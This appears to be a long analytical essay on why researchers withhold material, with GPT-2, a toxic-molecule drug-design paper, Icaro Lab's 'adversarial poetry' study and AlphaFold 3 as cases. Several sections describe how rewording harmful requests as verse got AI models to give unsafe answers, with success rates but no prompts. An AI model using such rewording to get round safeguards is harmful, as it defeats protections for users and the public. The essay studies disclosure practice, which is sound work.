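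Brundage gave a different account of the press access. He told The Verge that OpenAI had warned journalists that the model sometimes breaks, and had hoped they would find its faults. He said they did, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined". This is plausible, since a lab that only wanted to impress journalists could have sent them its best samples and kept the model to itself. Embargoes are also routine in science reporting. However, journalists were poorly placed to judge how much better GPT-2 was than earlier models, which is the first question specialists would have asked. OpenAI could have invited specialists at the same time to look for faults, and giving them access under contract would hardly have increased the risk of misuse.

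### Replication and the size of the danger

Critics also objected that nobody could check or build on the work. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a director of research at Nvidia, told The Verge in a personal capacity that the decision had "put academics at a big disadvantage", because few of them could afford to rebuild such a model. On Twitter she called it "Malicious BS". EFF compared GPT-2 with BERT, a language model that Google had published in full less than six months earlier and that other researchers had already used in a large body of work. EFF feared that companies with commercial reasons for secrecy would follow OpenAI's example, and asked the lab to give the full model at least to academics. Brundage replied that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the problem and was considering inviting more people to test the model.

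Anandkumar also argued that withholding the model hurt honest academics more than it hurt the governments and well-funded groups most likely to run propaganda campaigns, who could pay for the computing themselves. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting false news, doubted that better text would help its producers. He told The Verge that most of them copy and paste from other stories, and that spam filters rely on signals such as a sender's internet address as well as the wording. He thought OpenAI had not "spent enough time proving it was actually dangerous".

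The published evidence was thin. EFF described it as a bullet-point list of general risks. Hugh Zhang objected in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that OpenAI had based its case for the model's danger on a handful of selected samples. OpenAI had admitted choosing them by hand, and it estimated that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects.

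Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He was less worried about false articles than about faked public opinion. Someone had sent the US regulator large numbers of fake comments opposing net-neutrality rules, which were detected because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could have written a different comment each time. This partly answers Rao, because varied wording helps such a campaign even if the quality of the writing doesn't matter. Zelikman conceded that the actors with most to gain could build their own model, and he expected a copy to appear online within months. But he thought the field should practise on a low-stakes model before it had to decide about a high-stakes one.

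Some experts who took the danger seriously still leaned towards release. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had warned in the press that such models could fill Twitter and email with plausible prose and drown out everyone else. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he nevertheless set out the case for release, which he thought had received too little careful attention, but declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

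### The charge of publicity

Rao blamed the press coverage on the "narrative OpenAI set them" and on the embargo. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not". According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

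OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model probably brought GPT-2 extra attention. The Next Web found that coverage focused on the decision and that few outlets reported the technical progress. GPT-2 was a larger version of a known kind of model, which would not usually make front-page news. But nobody has measured how much coverage an open release would have received.

OpenAI stood to benefit from publicity in 2019. The February and November posts both end by inviting readers to apply for jobs. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter article that summarises Karen Hao's 2020 profile of the lab for MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in early 2019 that capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake, and soon afterwards accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. A lab seeking investors benefits from appearing to be ahead of others. The timing makes a publicity motive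 more believable, but it doesn't show that the coverage influenced Microsoft or that anyone at OpenAI planned it.

After Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office, The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported that she had found a "misalignment" between what the lab professed in public and how it worked in private. *OpenAI Under Fire* adds that unnamed critics accused OpenAI of overdramatising GPT-2 by withholding it, and that the lab had become more secretive while still seeking publicity. The critics' charge is an opinion about the decision, not testimony from people who took part in it. Hao's finding concerns the lab's general conduct a year after the announcement.

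OpenAI employees who spoke on the record described a real disagreement about safety. Nick Cammarata, a researcher, told The Gradient that colleagues who initially favoured release tended to soften their views as they considered the risks. Cammarata, who had an obvious reason to defend his employer, regretted that hobbyists and start-ups could not build on the model but thought the lab had acted responsibly.

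Brundage defended the decision after leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history "in a concerning way" after it described its handling of the model as "outsized caution" in March 2025. He no longer stood to gain from OpenAI's publicity, but as an author of the February post he was also defending his own record. Jack Clark, the lab's policy director in 2019, was more doubtful in retrospect. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him comparing the decision to a financial bet, where a trader can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

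### What the later studies found

OpenAI's partners supplied some of the evidence missing from the February announcement. For the August release, OpenAI reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which samples the readers saw, as a propagandist would, so the result measures what the model and a human editor could do together. OpenAI wrote that this and similar research made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's formal report on the process, explains that the time between releases allowed the lab to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

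In November OpenAI reported credibility scores from Cornell for text from three sizes of GPT-2. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI counted the small final increase, 0.19, in favour of releasing the full model. It was sensible to consider marginal risk, the extra danger compared with what people can already use. But in a staged release the developer sets the point of comparison, and it can find every step small if it always compares a model with the one it has just released. The full model looked only slightly riskier than what was already public because OpenAI had released the 774-million version in August. Compared with the 355-million version, the increase was 0.84.

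Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its own detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the lab judged too low to rely on without other evidence. To see why, suppose a website receives a million comments, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of the comments of each kind. It flags 9,500 machine-written comments, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged comments come from the model. With 99.9% accuracy, the lower end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, the share rises to 91%.

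OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. Hagendorff doubted that the lab's monitoring was reliable, because it concentrated on online communities and so could mostly find people who discussed their plans in public, which a capable state agency would not do. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda by doing so themselves for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had written in August that a partner's findings might change its plan to release the full model. It never specified which findings would change the plan, and the Middlebury finding did not change it.

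The lack of known misuse supports Rao's view that the danger was small. It is weaker evidence that the delay was a mistake, since most of the monitoring happened before the full model was public. A precaution can also be reasonable even if the harm never comes, as long as the risk looked serious beforehand and the precaution had few drawbacks.

### Copies, and the team behind GROVER

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their versions private, but two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports, from an interview with Gokaslan, that they wanted to show that a malicious actor could do the same and that withholding part of the work was therefore futile. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding slowed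 research on countermeasures more than replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output.

The two graduates' success shows that the secret could not last, as OpenAI had said from the start. A delay of several months may still have been useful, because the spammers and trolls the lab had in mind don't typically have the graduates' expertise. Another programmer, Connor Leahy, replicated the full model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that he withheld it to help establish norms of responsible release. At least one person outside OpenAI therefore took its argument seriously enough to give up the credit for publishing a finished model.

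Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built GROVER, a model in the style of GPT-2, to write false news as an attacker would, so that they could develop defences. Like OpenAI, they withheld the largest version at first, partly because of OpenAI's argument, according to Crootof. But they published code for building the model and the data set, which OpenAI had withheld. For a time researchers could get the larger weights by emailing the team, which released them to everyone several months later. The Allen Institute also offered a website where, as Hagendorff observed, anyone could generate a false article on any subject.

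GROVER's release protected less against misuse than OpenAI's did, but it let other researchers check the work while the restriction lasted. A skilled attacker could rebuild the model from the code and data, and an unskilled one could use the website, so withholding the weights mainly prevented people from running GROVER privately and in bulk. OpenAI could also have let researchers check its work in February while keeping the full model from the general public, which would have answered Anandkumar's complaint and much of EFF's.

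### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

People arguing over GPT-2 and GROVER borrowed heavily from computer security. OpenAI called its decision "responsible disclosure", the usual term for warning a program's maker of a flaw before publishing it. EFF objected that no maker could repair the weakness, an objection Partnership on AI also raised about fake video. EFF added that responsible disclosure always ends in publication. Gokaslan used the same analogy to argue that OpenAI was too slow, because the delay for a software flaw is often only about a month.

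Shevlane and Dafoe examine when the analogy holds. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and also whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. The benefit to defenders depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how easily it can spread. Software flaws do well on all these points. A programmer can often write a complete repair within weeks and send it to every user automatically.

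Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. A rich government could have built its own GPT-2, and a spammer with no technical skill could not have used a paper about it, but a moderately skilled person with the weights could have started misusing it at once. Defenders have no equivalent of a software patch. Detectors of generated text make mistakes, and every website would have to adopt them separately. The conclusion doesn't show that OpenAI was right to withhold the model, because it leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress.

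Their analysis also favours releases that help defenders more than attackers. The samples of GPT-2 text that OpenAI published in May fit this description, because they let researchers train detectors without letting anyone generate new text. The detector that OpenAI released in November fits it less well because, as the lab admitted, attackers could use it to learn how to escape detection.

Critics often said that withholding was pointless because someone else would soon publish. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a single team should not decide on this basis, because if every team did, all of them would publish and the prediction would come true because they believed it. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. By that standard, the Brown students' copy is evidence that OpenAI was less likely to succeed, but not that its decision was wrong.

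The same paper describes a case in which the argument for openness changed but the conclusion did not. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a language model in full, he wrote that these models did carry dangers and that researchers needed access to them for that reason. He may have changed his mind, but a team that releases a model also gains users and citations, so its safety reasoning deserves the same suspicion as that of a lab that withholds one.

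### What the five questions reveal about GPT-2

OpenAI gave its safety reason for the staged release on the first day. Almost a year earlier, it had written in its charter, a public statement of principles, that it expected safety concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing". The reason was therefore not an afterthought, and a lab that wanted only publicity would have had less cause to announce the policy so far ahead.

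OpenAI's choice of what to withhold fit the danger fairly well. Without the weights, an ordinary spammer could not run the full model, and without the training code and data, a competent team needed longer to rebuild it. But the danger did not require excluding academics, as OpenAI implicitly conceded when it began sharing the model with partners.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2's dangers, no independent assessment of them had been published. Crootof warns of a "pretext problem", in which a developer overstates a risk to justify secrecy that serves its own interests, and she recommends that developers disclose what a system can do so that others can judge the stated reason. She credits OpenAI with doing this, whereas EFF thought it had offered nothing like a rigorous assessment. Both are partly right, since OpenAI published test scores and samples that showed what GPT-2 could do, but little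 to show what a malicious user would gain from it. The universities that later studied the model were partners OpenAI had chosen, though some of their findings, such as Middlebury's on extremists, were unflattering to a lab about to release it.

By the November release, OpenAI had nine months of observation and its partners' results, which fits a safety motive. Rival models had also appeared, which fits either motive. OpenAI did not launch a product based on GPT-2 at that point or announce a final paper in a series. By publishing the full weights, it gave up exclusive use of the model, which a lab protecting future sales or papers would have had reason to keep. The release is much weaker evidence against a desire for publicity, because OpenAI had already received the press coverage and would not lose it by releasing the model.

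OpenAI lost some users and citations during the nine months it withheld GPT-2, along with much goodwill among researchers. The lab may not have foreseen how angry they would be, so the lost goodwill shows little about what it was willing to sacrifice. It gave up no revenue because it had no GPT-2 product to sell. That changed in 2020, when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 and gave a commercial reason as well as a safety reason: "commercializing the technology helps us pay for our ongoing AI research".

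## Small teams that announced a danger and kept back the evidence

OpenAI could eventually let people test its warnings about GPT-2 by releasing the model. In some papers the danger is the whole finding, so authors who withhold the details also withhold the evidence for their main claim. Two small teams with commercial ties published such papers, one in 2022 and the other in 2025. The press covered both papers widely, and each team let someone outside the team see what it had left out.

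### A drug-design company's warning

In March 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a short article by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, who had found that software for designing medicines could propose highly toxic molecules instead. Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the North Carolina company that built the software, and Urbina worked there too. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology might be misused. The four wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

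The article outlined the exercise and summarized the results, but left out details of the approach. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the slides for a later talk, Ekins recalled that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before the authors submitted it. The authors had already censored themselves, but the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more details. This is good evidence of a real safety concern, because the editor and reviewers had no stake in the company's sales or later papers. Spiez Laboratory's approval is weaker evidence because, according to Hendrix (2022) in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, the laboratory was one of the authors' own institutions, though Invernizzi contributed in a personal capacity.

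The reviewers could judge the computer work because they had access to the withheld details. They were less able to judge the danger, since the toxicity figures were only predictions and anyone who wanted to cause harm would still have had to make the substance. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. If that is right, the reviewed article exaggerated the danger, but leaving out the details did little damage.

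Journalists could report the warning without those details. Hendrix covered it on 15 March. Nine days later, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) promoted the article, which Lentzos had co-written while at King's, as a "wake-up call". Ekins lists 16 newspapers, magazines and broadcasters that were interested, including the *Financial Times* and the BBC. He also spoke to White House officials, took a call from the FBI, and heard from companies, institutes and government bodies about collaborations and business ideas.

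The attention was valuable for a small company, but Ekins and his colleagues do not seem to have planned it. According to his slides, the journal released the article by accident, before telling them. It would also be odd for a company seeking customers to announce that its product can design poisons. Ekins later asked of the publication, "should it have even happened?"

### Icaro Lab's withheld prompts

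On 20 November 2025, researchers at Icaro Lab in Rome posted a preprint, a paper not yet peer-reviewed, reporting that 25 AI models from nine companies gave unsafe answers to 62% of the harmful requests the team had reworded by hand. Icaro Lab is a joint project of Sapienza University and DEXAI, which Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI models' safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds*, describes as "an AI safety evaluation company". According to *DEXAI*, a profile by the research project LUCIA, the firm helps clients and institutions evaluate the design and social effects of AI.

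The preprint named the technique, "adversarial poetry", and gave its success rates and one harmless example. The team withheld the 20 prompts it had written by hand. It told *Wired*, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the technique is "probably easier than one might think, which is precisely why we're being cautious". DW also attributed the lack of examples to security in *AI language models duped by poems* (2025).

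*Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* (Farrant, 2025) reported that the team had contacted all nine companies before publication and offered them the full data set. By 1 December only Anthropic had replied, confirming that it was reviewing the study. The offer makes it unlikely that the team had invented or inflated its results, because any company with reason to dispute them could have tried the prompts. It also gave the people best able to fix the weakness access to the evidence.

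Matteo Prandi, a co-author, told The Verge that the prompts were too dangerous to release, but also that "almost everybody can do" the same, according to Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*. If almost anyone can write such prompts, withholding 20 of them protects the public only a little.

The preprint's results give a rough idea of how much the withheld prompts would help an attacker. Besides writing prompts by hand, the team had an AI model reword about 1,200 requests from a standard safety test, and these succeeded 43% of the time. Someone who knew only the published idea might therefore do about two-thirds as well as someone with the withheld prompts. The comparison is loose because the two sets contained different requests. It also leaves out effort, since someone may copy a prompt from a paper without being willing to develop one.

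### The charge of advertising

In a headline on 24 November, David Gerard, who writes the website Pivot to AI, called the preprint marketing and told readers not to cite it. A commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog linked to the article and pointed out that most of the preprint's authors had ties to DEXAI, but hesitated to accuse them of as much bad faith as Gerard had. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, disagreed with the decision to withhold the prompts and wanted the team to release its data.

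DEXAI did have something to gain. Bertuzzi reported that the researchers saw their results as evidence that leading AI companies were not complying with the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply that August. A firm that evaluates AI will find more clients if developers and regulators believe that existing safeguards are failing. Prandi also told The Verge that "riddles" would have described the technique more accurately, "but poetry was probably a much better name". He and his colleagues evidently cared how the work would sound, but so do many academics who have no company to promote, and people who sincerely want to warn the public also need its attention.

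The charge of advertising is mainly about the announcement. Judging by most of the headlines, the finding seems to have been enough to attract coverage without the secrecy. Farrant, Bertuzzi and DW all led with chatbots failing when they read verse, and Hendrix's 2022 headline about the drug-design article was also about the danger. Reporters covering GPT-2 had instead focused on OpenAI's refusal to release it.

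The secrecy produced some extra coverage. Futurism, where Landymore works, reported on the Icaro study when it appeared and ran a second article the next month because Prandi had called the prompts too dangerous to release. The researchers may only have been answering The Verge's question honestly, but a firm that wanted publicity would have had reason to give the same answer.

If the team had released the prompts, other researchers could have used them to test new models and would have cited the preprint each time. Developers outside the nine companies could also have tested their safeguards, which is a good argument for Schneier's position. The team kept the credit for the idea but gave up an unknown number of citations by withholding the prompts.

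### What the later papers used

Both teams published again on the same subject, but the order of the papers does not show that either team withheld material to keep later papers for itself. Showing that would require later papers that other groups could not have written without the withheld material.

The 2022 drug-design article had a follow-up by the same four authors, published in 2023 in the *Journal of Chemical Information and Modeling*. Ekins summarises its ten recommendations, which include better ethics training, restricted access to software and a statement in each publication of how others might misuse the work. The company may have used the withheld details in its own work, but anyone who had read the 2022 article could have made these recommendations without them.

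Icaro Lab's next paper, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, appeared in January 2026 and applied the same general approach to another literary form. The lab again withheld its prompts and the models' answers. A rival could have written a similar paper from the published idea, especially after Federico Pierucci, one of the lab's researchers, told DW in December that the team wanted to know whether fairy tales would also work. A team afraid of losing its next paper to a rival would have been wiser not to mention this, unless the paper was nearly finished and the team wanted to show it had the idea first.

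In April 2026 the lab published a benchmark, a standard set of tests, that covers several styles of writing. It begins with harmful requests from MLCommons, the industry consortium whose safety test also supplied the 1,200 requests in the November study. That source was open to other researchers, and the lab could have built the benchmark without the 20 withheld prompts.

The withheld prompts would be more useful for explaining the weakness. Pierucci told DW that the team was running precise experiments to find out which feature of the wording deceives the models, and the January paper's subtitle refers to a research agenda on the models' inner workings. The most effective prompts would suit such experiments, and outsiders would have to write their own or ask the lab. The team therefore has some advantage in its later work, but its published papers give little reason to think that this is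 why it withheld the prompts. Others have taken up the idea without them. *Adversarial Poetry*, from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, discusses the lab's work in connection with theories of language and narrative.

### Too many attack papers

A jailbreak is a method of getting an AI model to answer requests it should refuse. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, complains that jailbreak papers keep appearing and that most of them look the same. It compares the field to the years when teams competed to raise their accuracy scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

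The author distinguishes finding a new vulnerability from finding a better attack on a known one. The author says a typical paper studies models already known to be vulnerable to one method and shows that a variation succeeds 5% more often. Many of these variations put a harmful request in yet another fictional setting. In computer security, by contrast, the author recalls that after the classic article on one common type of software flaw, researchers made their names with fundamentally different attacks or with defences, rather than writing hundreds of papers on further examples of the same flaw.

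Conferences that reward novelty make this kind of repetition attractive. A new wording counts as novel, takes little work to test and yields a success rate that authors can compare with the last paper's. When a developer fixes its model against one wording, the next one becomes publishable. This can happen even when the prompts are published, but withholding them makes it worse, because readers can't tell whether a paper has found a new weakness or renamed an old one. The post's author values jailbreaks as tools for testing safeguards, but other researchers can't use the ones that are withheld.

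Icaro Lab's work is partly open to this criticism, since moving from verse to tales and then to other styles looks like a series of variations. But a broad test can show that safety training fails whenever the style is unfamiliar, which is more informative than one more successful attack. The research on why the rewording works is also closer to what the post's author wants from the field.

### Checking a claim without publishing the material

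A reader who doubts a withheld result can ask for someone trustworthy to check the material in private instead of demanding its publication. The check can be small. Icaro Lab's 20 prompts and 25 models make 500 prompt-model pairs. If a reviewer reran 20 random pairs, a true success rate of 62% would give about 12 unsafe answers. If the true rate were 30%, the reviewer would see 12 or more in only about one attempt in 200.

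Rerunning the prompts would not expose every exaggeration. A team might write 200 prompts and report only the best 20, which would work just as well for a reviewer. The reviewer would need the other 180 too, and would have to check how the team decided which answers were unsafe. Companies may also have changed their models since the team tested them.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in AI systems, publishes cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results. It shares full transcripts in confidence with the journals or conferences reviewing the paper, and with the affected companies so they can fix the weaknesses. The study also offers reviewers a cryptographic commitment, a code they can use to confirm that everyone received the same unaltered files. The code works like the hash Partnership on AI suggested for proving priority.

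*BioDisclose* (2026) tests whether AI models give out dangerous biomedical information. It plans to publish the scoring rules, the analysis code and redacted prompts, and to restrict access to the rest. Readers could then follow the whole procedure and repeat the calculations, but they would have to trust the researchers' description of the redacted prompts.

It matters who chooses the people who check withheld evidence. In its January paper, Icaro Lab invites researchers with a legitimate interest to apply for access, which it grants case by case and "solely at our discretion". This is better than offering no access, but the lab could turn away a critic or a competitor and nobody would know. When a journal holds the material, as in the drug-design case, the authors don't choose who examines it.

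Companies are useful judges of whether an attack works, since they can run it on their own systems, but they may not answer. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), which covers flaws in software that lets AI programs make purchases, says its researchers notified three organisations on 6 July. Google's reward programme for reported flaws declined the reports, and the other two organisations had not responded when the preprint appeared. The researchers had set a deadline of 4 October, when they would publish everything whether or not anyone had replied. A deadline like this prevents private reporting from becoming permanent secrecy, but it suits flaws that a company can repair in 90 days better than a weakness shared by most chatbots.

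*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) withholds its attack prompts and code, and does not break down each system's results by type of harm. Before publication, MLCommons showed its preliminary results and disclosure plan to outside experts. Child-safety specialists advised that publishing each system's results in their area would help organisations that respond to abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future releases. MLCommons also lets the companies it tests decline publication under certain conditions, so a missing result may reflect a company's wishes as well as concern about harm.

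### How the two papers compare

Both teams gave safety as their reason from the start, so neither can have invented it to turn away colleagues who asked for the data. The papers differ more clearly on the other points that the five questions cover.

Neither team seems to have lost much by withholding material. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals left some detail out of an article that still brought it invitations and business enquiries. Icaro Lab lost citations from researchers who would have used its prompts, but gained a second round of coverage for refusing to share them. Because the teams gave up so little, withholding is weak evidence of sincerity in both cases, and slightly weaker in Icaro Lab's.

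The drug-design team matched what it withheld to the danger it described better than Icaro Lab did. The withheld details could have saved a capable person work, and leaving them out did not weaken the general warning. The match was still imperfect because, as the team acknowledged, similar software was freely available. Icaro Lab published the idea, which was the easiest part to misuse, and withheld examples that it said almost anyone could produce. If Icaro Lab was sincere, it probably overestimated how much protection this gave.

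Only Icaro Lab's later conduct provides much evidence about release. *AHB*, an entry in Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of AI safety tests, links to the lab's code for the April benchmark and directs users there for the data set. The entry does not establish whether the data set includes the 20 original prompts. But by then the lab was letting outsiders run a related set of attacks, even though in its own results these still succeeded more than half the time across 31 models. Perhaps the lab had come to value wider testing more than secrecy, or perhaps it wanted citations, which a benchmark is unlikely to earn unless others can use it.

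The drug-design article also had a stronger independent check than Icaro Lab's work. Its reviewers could see the withheld details before the journal accepted it, and they pressed for further cuts. Icaro Lab offered its evidence to companies that could test it, but Anthropic confirmed only that a review was under way.

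## AlphaFold 3: a Nature paper without its code

AlphaFold 3 is an AI model that predicts the three-dimensional arrangement of proteins together with the molecules they interact with, such as DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Biologists can use it to study how a protein works, and drug companies to see where a new medicine would attach. Google DeepMind built the model with its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company, and *Nature* published their paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. The developers gave a commercial reason and, unlike Icaro Lab and the drug-design team, did not say that the withheld material was dangerous. The journal's editor raised the issue of biosecurity.

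### What readers got

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) described how the model works and how it was trained. Its supplement set out 31 algorithms in pseudocode, which people can read but computers can't run. All the training data came from public sources. But the paper's statement on code ended with "Code is not provided", and Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs also withheld the model's weights. Outsiders could use the model only through AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial work.

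Researchers had expected DeepMind to release AlphaFold 3's code because it had released AlphaFold 2's in 2021. That earlier release also helped DeepMind. Outside researchers discovered almost immediately that small changes to the input let AlphaFold 2 predict how proteins interact, as Abramson and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction to the AlphaFold 3 paper.

The server allowed 10 requests a day at first and later 20, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. This was enough for a biologist interested in a few proteins but not for someone testing the model's accuracy. The paper's antibody results cover 71 structures, each run from 1,000 random starting points. If one request counts as one run, repeating all 71,000 runs at 10 a day would take more than 19 years. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* wrote that a dozen students with 20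 requests each could run about 7,000 structures a month. At that rate, the 71,000 runs would take about ten months.

Users could choose molecules only from a fixed list, which the Fraser Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, put at 20 natural metabolites and ions. Yet one of the paper's main claims was that AlphaFold 3 predicts how small molecules bind to proteins far more accurately than existing software. The evidence came from a public test set of 428 structures. The authors supplied their predictions for that set, so readers could check the scores, but they could not try a molecule of their own, as a drug designer would want to.

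### Nature's rule and its reviewers

*Nature* requires authors "to make materials, data, code, and associated protocols promptly available to readers". *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an opinion article in Undark by the computer-science student Bryce Johnson, quotes this rule and notes that the journal's editors reserve the right to decide whether authors must release all their code. Because the editors can make exceptions, the rule gives readers little assurance that they will get a paper's code.

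The journal also has a policy on giving reviewers access to code. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, one of the three reviewers thanked by name in the paper, asked for the code repeatedly and did not get it. GEN reports that he warned the editors against publishing without it, and that *Nature* did not show him the revised paper before it appeared. Unlike the reviewers of the 2022 drug-design article, who had seen the withheld material, Dunbrack had to judge claims about AlphaFold 3's accuracy without being able to run it.

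### Who gave which reason

Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at DeepMind, told a *Nature* reporter that the company had to balance access for scientists with "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The restrictions fit this reason, since the server's licence excluded commercial use and its list of molecules excluded new drugs. The paper disclosed that all but three of its authors had commercial interests in the work, and that their organisations had filed provisional patent applications, which secure an early date for a claim to an invention.

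Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, gave a different impression when Retraction Watch asked about the missing code. She said that the journal weighs many factors in such decisions, but named only "the potential implications for biosecurity and the ethical challenges this presents". She may have been describing the policy in general, and she did not say that biosecurity was the reason in this case. But someone who read only her statement could easily conclude that the journal had let the authors withhold the code because it was dangerous.

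The developers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to GEN, John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, told the press that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and found that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risks. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, which DeepMind published on the day of the launch, Griffin, Howard and colleagues concluded that the model "can be safely released".

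### What "released" meant

If "released" includes the weights, DeepMind rejected the safety reason for withholding them on the same day it withheld them. If it refers only to the server, the company may have considered the weights more dangerous and not discussed them.

The note never mentions releasing code or weights. It says scientists can use most of the model's capabilities through the server, and it lists Google's storing and running AlphaFold 3 on its own infrastructure as a precaution. It also announces a trial in which the server would block a small number of viral protein sequences. Taken literally, the conclusion applies to the server and not to downloadable weights.

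However, most of the arguments for that conclusion would apply to the weights too. Griffin and colleagues argue that AlphaFold 3 cannot design new proteins and that it adds no material risk compared with other readily available prediction tools. Both points would also hold for a copy on someone else's computer. DeepMind could not block viral sequences on a downloaded copy, but Griffin and colleagues describe the block as an experiment to prepare for more powerful models, and do not claim that AlphaFold 3 needs it to be safe. DeepMind therefore gave no safety reason for withholding the weights.

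The comparison with other tools seems to conflict with the paper. Abramson and colleagues wrote that no publicly available system could handle arbitrary combinations of molecule types, so they had nothing to compare AlphaFold 3 with on such data. Both statements can be true, because a better prediction may be very useful to a drug designer but of little use to someone making a weapon, who faces harder problems than predicting structures. But the companies stood to gain from making the model look unprecedented in the paper and unremarkable in the comparison.

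In September 2023, DeepMind published an earlier model, AlphaMissense, which helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. It released the code but withheld parts of the model. Undark quotes DeepMind's reason, to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications", and reports that an outside biosafety expert helped assess the decision. Johnson argues that if DeepMind was concerned about misuse of AlphaFold 3, it should have said so directly, and *Nature* should have demanded a similar release of the code. DeepMind's silence is some evidence that it had no such concern, because it had cited safety before and scientists would probably have preferred a safety reason to a commercial one.

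### The open letter

Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN that emails were "flying" between researchers within an hour of publication. She, Dunbrack and eight others wrote an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, which they submitted to *Nature* on 14 May. They argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that even then researchers might be unable to confirm that it matched the original. They accepted that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, but they objected that the companies had used a journal's authority to support results that nobody could reproduce. In their view, the AlphaFold 3 paper disclosed as much as one would expect of "an announcement on a company website".

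After more than 500 people had signed, the developers announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. By the end of May, more than 1,000 people had signed. The protest probably caused the promise, or at least brought it forward. The companies may already have been considering a release, but if they had planned one, they could have avoided much of the criticism by mentioning it on 8 May. The same argument applies to OpenAI's "original" plan for GPT-2.

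*Nature* defended itself on 22 May in an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024). As GEN summarises it, the editorial observed that most of the world's research is privately funded and never appears in peer-reviewed journals, and argued that journals should work with companies to publish more of it. James Fraser, who co-wrote the letter, replied that many companies want the *Nature* "stamp" of approval and that the journal had bent its standards to provide it. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University saw a double standard, because journals expect academics to provide their code.

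### Release for academics, and copies for everyone else

The companies released the code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024, according to an update on Isomorphic Labs' website, almost exactly when they had promised. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, quoting *Nature*'s news coverage, explains that anyone could download the code for non-commercial work, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the page that hosts the code, prohibits the use of weights not received directly from Google.

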